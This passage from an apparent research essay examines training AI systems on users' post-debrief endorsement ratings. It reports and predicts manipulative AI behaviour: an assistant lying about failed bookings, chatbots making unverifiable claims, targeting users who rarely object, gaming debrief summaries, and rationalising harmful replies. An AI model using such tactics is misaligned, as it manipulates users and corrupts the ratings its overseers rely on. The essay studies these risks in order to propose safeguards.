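Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted. These low ratings are only partly reassuring, because the researchers often identified such cases by the regret that users expressed. A user whose message ends a relationship soon learns that something went wrong, but one who now believes in a conspiracy may never learn this. Most of the users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them continued to believe them.

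The people who click these buttons may not be typical, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more careful reply. Still, the results are a good reason to debrief people before asking whether they approve.

The researchers also tested a preference model, a kind of reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. Claude generated candidate prompts, and the researchers kept the 360 most likely to lead a model to take over the user's judgment. Picking the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies barely changed how often the chosen reply took over the user's judgment. Training on human preferences therefore doesn't always make this problem worse, but it didn't correct it here.

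### What a reward for endorsement would favor

A debrief would remove some of the bad incentives. A user who gave a thumbs-up for a booking would presumably take it back on learning that the booking didn't exist. Lies like this would no longer earn good ratings, so training would favor whatever users still accept after the debrief. The model wouldn't need to plan any of this. The effects below are all predictions, although researchers have observed parallels to some of them.

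Suppose a chatbot earns a point whenever it persuades someone to support closing a street to cars and they still endorse that change after a debrief on how it persuaded them. Early in training, it sometimes invents visitor figures and sometimes claims that children who grow up near quiet streets become kinder adults. The debrief exposes the invented figures, so people reject the change and the chatbot earns nothing. But hardly anyone can check the claim about kinder adults, so people who found it convincing keep their new view and the chatbot earns a point. Over training, it comes to make mostly claims that participants can't judge, and a more thorough debrief wouldn't help them much.

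People seem to struggle when they can't check an AI's claims. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed science, logic and probability questions with an AI. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, an AI that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong. Without the answers, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers concluded that the AI's record made no difference. The experiments reveal a weakness that training could exploit, but they don't show a model exploiting it, because nobody trained one on these people's reactions.

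Rewarding a chatbot when people accept its method would favor tactics that sound harmless in a debrief. If people object to flattery, the chatbot could do better by asking which traffic problem worries them most and never mentioning the drawbacks of a closure. Williams and colleagues saw something similar when they used another AI model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. The booking assistant stopped lying about failed bookings, but it learned to talk people out of travelling. A debrief could truthfully describe that as "asked whether you still wanted to travel", and few people would object.

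Training could also concentrate the chatbot's influence on people who rarely object, as it did with the 2% of simulated users. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 people accept 95% of the belief changes an AI causes, and the other 800 accept half. A chatbot that persuades 40% of each group has an acceptance rate of 59%. If it learns to persuade 80% of the first group and only 10% of the second, its rate rises to 80%, although neither group has become happier with how it argues. The developer could count everyone who isn't persuaded as a zero, so that the chatbot no longer gains by avoiding people who are more likely to object. But the chatbot would then score higher by persuading more people, so the developer would be training it to persuade.

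The most speculative prediction is that the chatbot would come to influence the wording of the debrief, which could happen if the debrief relies on an automatic summary of the transcript. A chatbot that begins with "Let's look at both sides" and then presents only one might get a summary that calls the conversation balanced, and people would judge it more kindly.

A debrief could also be misleading if it relies on the model's own account of its tactics. When Williams and colleagues asked their trained models to write out their reasoning, the models almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user. The training hadn't rewarded any written reasoning, so a debrief could mislead people in this way even if nobody had ever rewarded the model for misleading debriefs.

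### A standard that doesn't ask the persuaded person

One way around these problems is to judge an AI's influence without asking the people it influenced. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls as its standard. In these polls, a representative sample of citizens gives its views on policies, reads balanced material, discusses the policies in small groups, questions competing experts and then gives its views again. If a chatbot changes opinions in the same direction as this process, the researchers take that as preliminary evidence that its influence is healthy.

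Each of 4,088 Americans was randomly assigned to one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters discussed policy proposals with the model, and the rest discussed travel. The 65 proposals, on subjects such as taxes, energy and how chatbots should behave, came from four earlier deliberative polls. The models were not instructed to persuade anyone.

Average opinion on the proposals tended to move in the same direction as it had in the polls, a pattern the researchers didn't find among people who talked about travel. But the polls had narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10, while the chatbots left it about the same (a rise of 0.03, which could easily be chance). Hewitt and colleagues suggest this may be because chatbots agree with people more readily than political opponents do, though they didn't test the idea.

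People also rated the six models quite differently. GPT-5, for example, scored lower than the others on most questions about how accurate, compelling and enjoyable the conversation was. Yet the researchers found no significant overall difference in how the models changed opinions. This suggests that people's impressions of a chatbot are a poor guide to its influence on them, although it doesn't prove that the models' effects were equal.

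Hewitt and colleagues don't recommend training models to match the polls. A chatbot could produce the same result by worse means. It could also have better information than the citizens in the poll, in which case it would be wrong to penalize it for moving opinion in the opposite direction.

The same warning applies to endorsement ratings, probably with more force. Politeness and belief perseverance can raise a rating even when the conversation was bad. Resentment can lead people to reject a true belief, and training on that rejection would teach the model to avoid unwelcome truths. A chatbot can't influence the people polled, who finished deliberating years ago, but it has just been talking to the people who give endorsement ratings.

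However, deliberative polls can't replace the ratings. They cover only some subjects, their results go out of date, and someone has to choose the balanced material. They also can't show whether the AI treated a particular person fairly. If deliberation raised support for solar power and a chatbot raised it by the same amount with invented figures, the chatbot would match the poll, even though the people it misled could reject its method once they learned about it.

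### Safeguards and what they cost

The most important safeguard is to keep the ratings out of training. When acceptance falls, developers can read the transcripts, look for a cause, and fix it. For example, an instruction to be warm may have led the system to flatter people. This is slower than training on the ratings, and developers would give up what may be the best feedback available while perhaps still training on thumbs-up clicks, which are worse. It will also be hard to keep the ratings entirely separate from training, because anyone who sees them may use them to choose between versions of the system.

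A developer who trains on the ratings anyway could keep a second debrief, by a different writer, for testing only. If acceptance rises after the debrief used in training but not after the other one, the model has probably learned to persuade people in ways they still accept after reading that particular text. *CharacterFlywheel* describes a similar problem. One reward model scored version 12 of the chatbot above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons, but another, trained on different data, did so in only 43.7%. Users' depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. The developers now treat a large gap between the two reward models as a sign that training has gone too far. Using a second debrief requires more participants, and it would miss any weakness that both texts share.

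Someone other than the developer should write the debriefs, because the developer has a reason to write gentle ones if they raise its model's ratings. The outside writer would need the model's instructions and some users' conversations, which raises trade-secret and privacy problems. Outsiders can also have their own agenda, as the Reddit moderators did, so the developer should be able to correct factual errors but not choose the tone.

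Developers also need to debrief some ordinary users, because paid participants discussing a street closure can't show how the AI treats someone who relies on it every day. To measure a change in belief, developers would have to ask users what they believe before the conversation, which might make them wary. Users who agree to take part may also be unusually trusting.

Some of these users will be in distress. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 conversations, so a sample of 3,900 would include around 13 such people. Learning in the middle of a crisis that a chatbot has misled them could harm them, so the developer would have to offer help first and delay or skip the questions. The developer would then have the least information about the people most at risk.

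Asking again a few months later might reveal regrets that a same-day rating misses. After the failed GPT‑4o update, OpenAI planned to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight, according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Later ratings should help with advice that turns out badly, but people who never discover that a belief is false can remain satisfied with it for years.

Finally, developers should report acceptance of the belief and acceptance of the method separately, and show both for different groups of users. They would then have no single score for ranking models, and the figures for smaller groups would be less certain. But a single score can obscure the mistreatment of a small group. If a model mistreats 2% of users and all of them reject its method, the overall acceptance rate falls by at most 2 points, which is less than the margin of error in a sample of 1,000.
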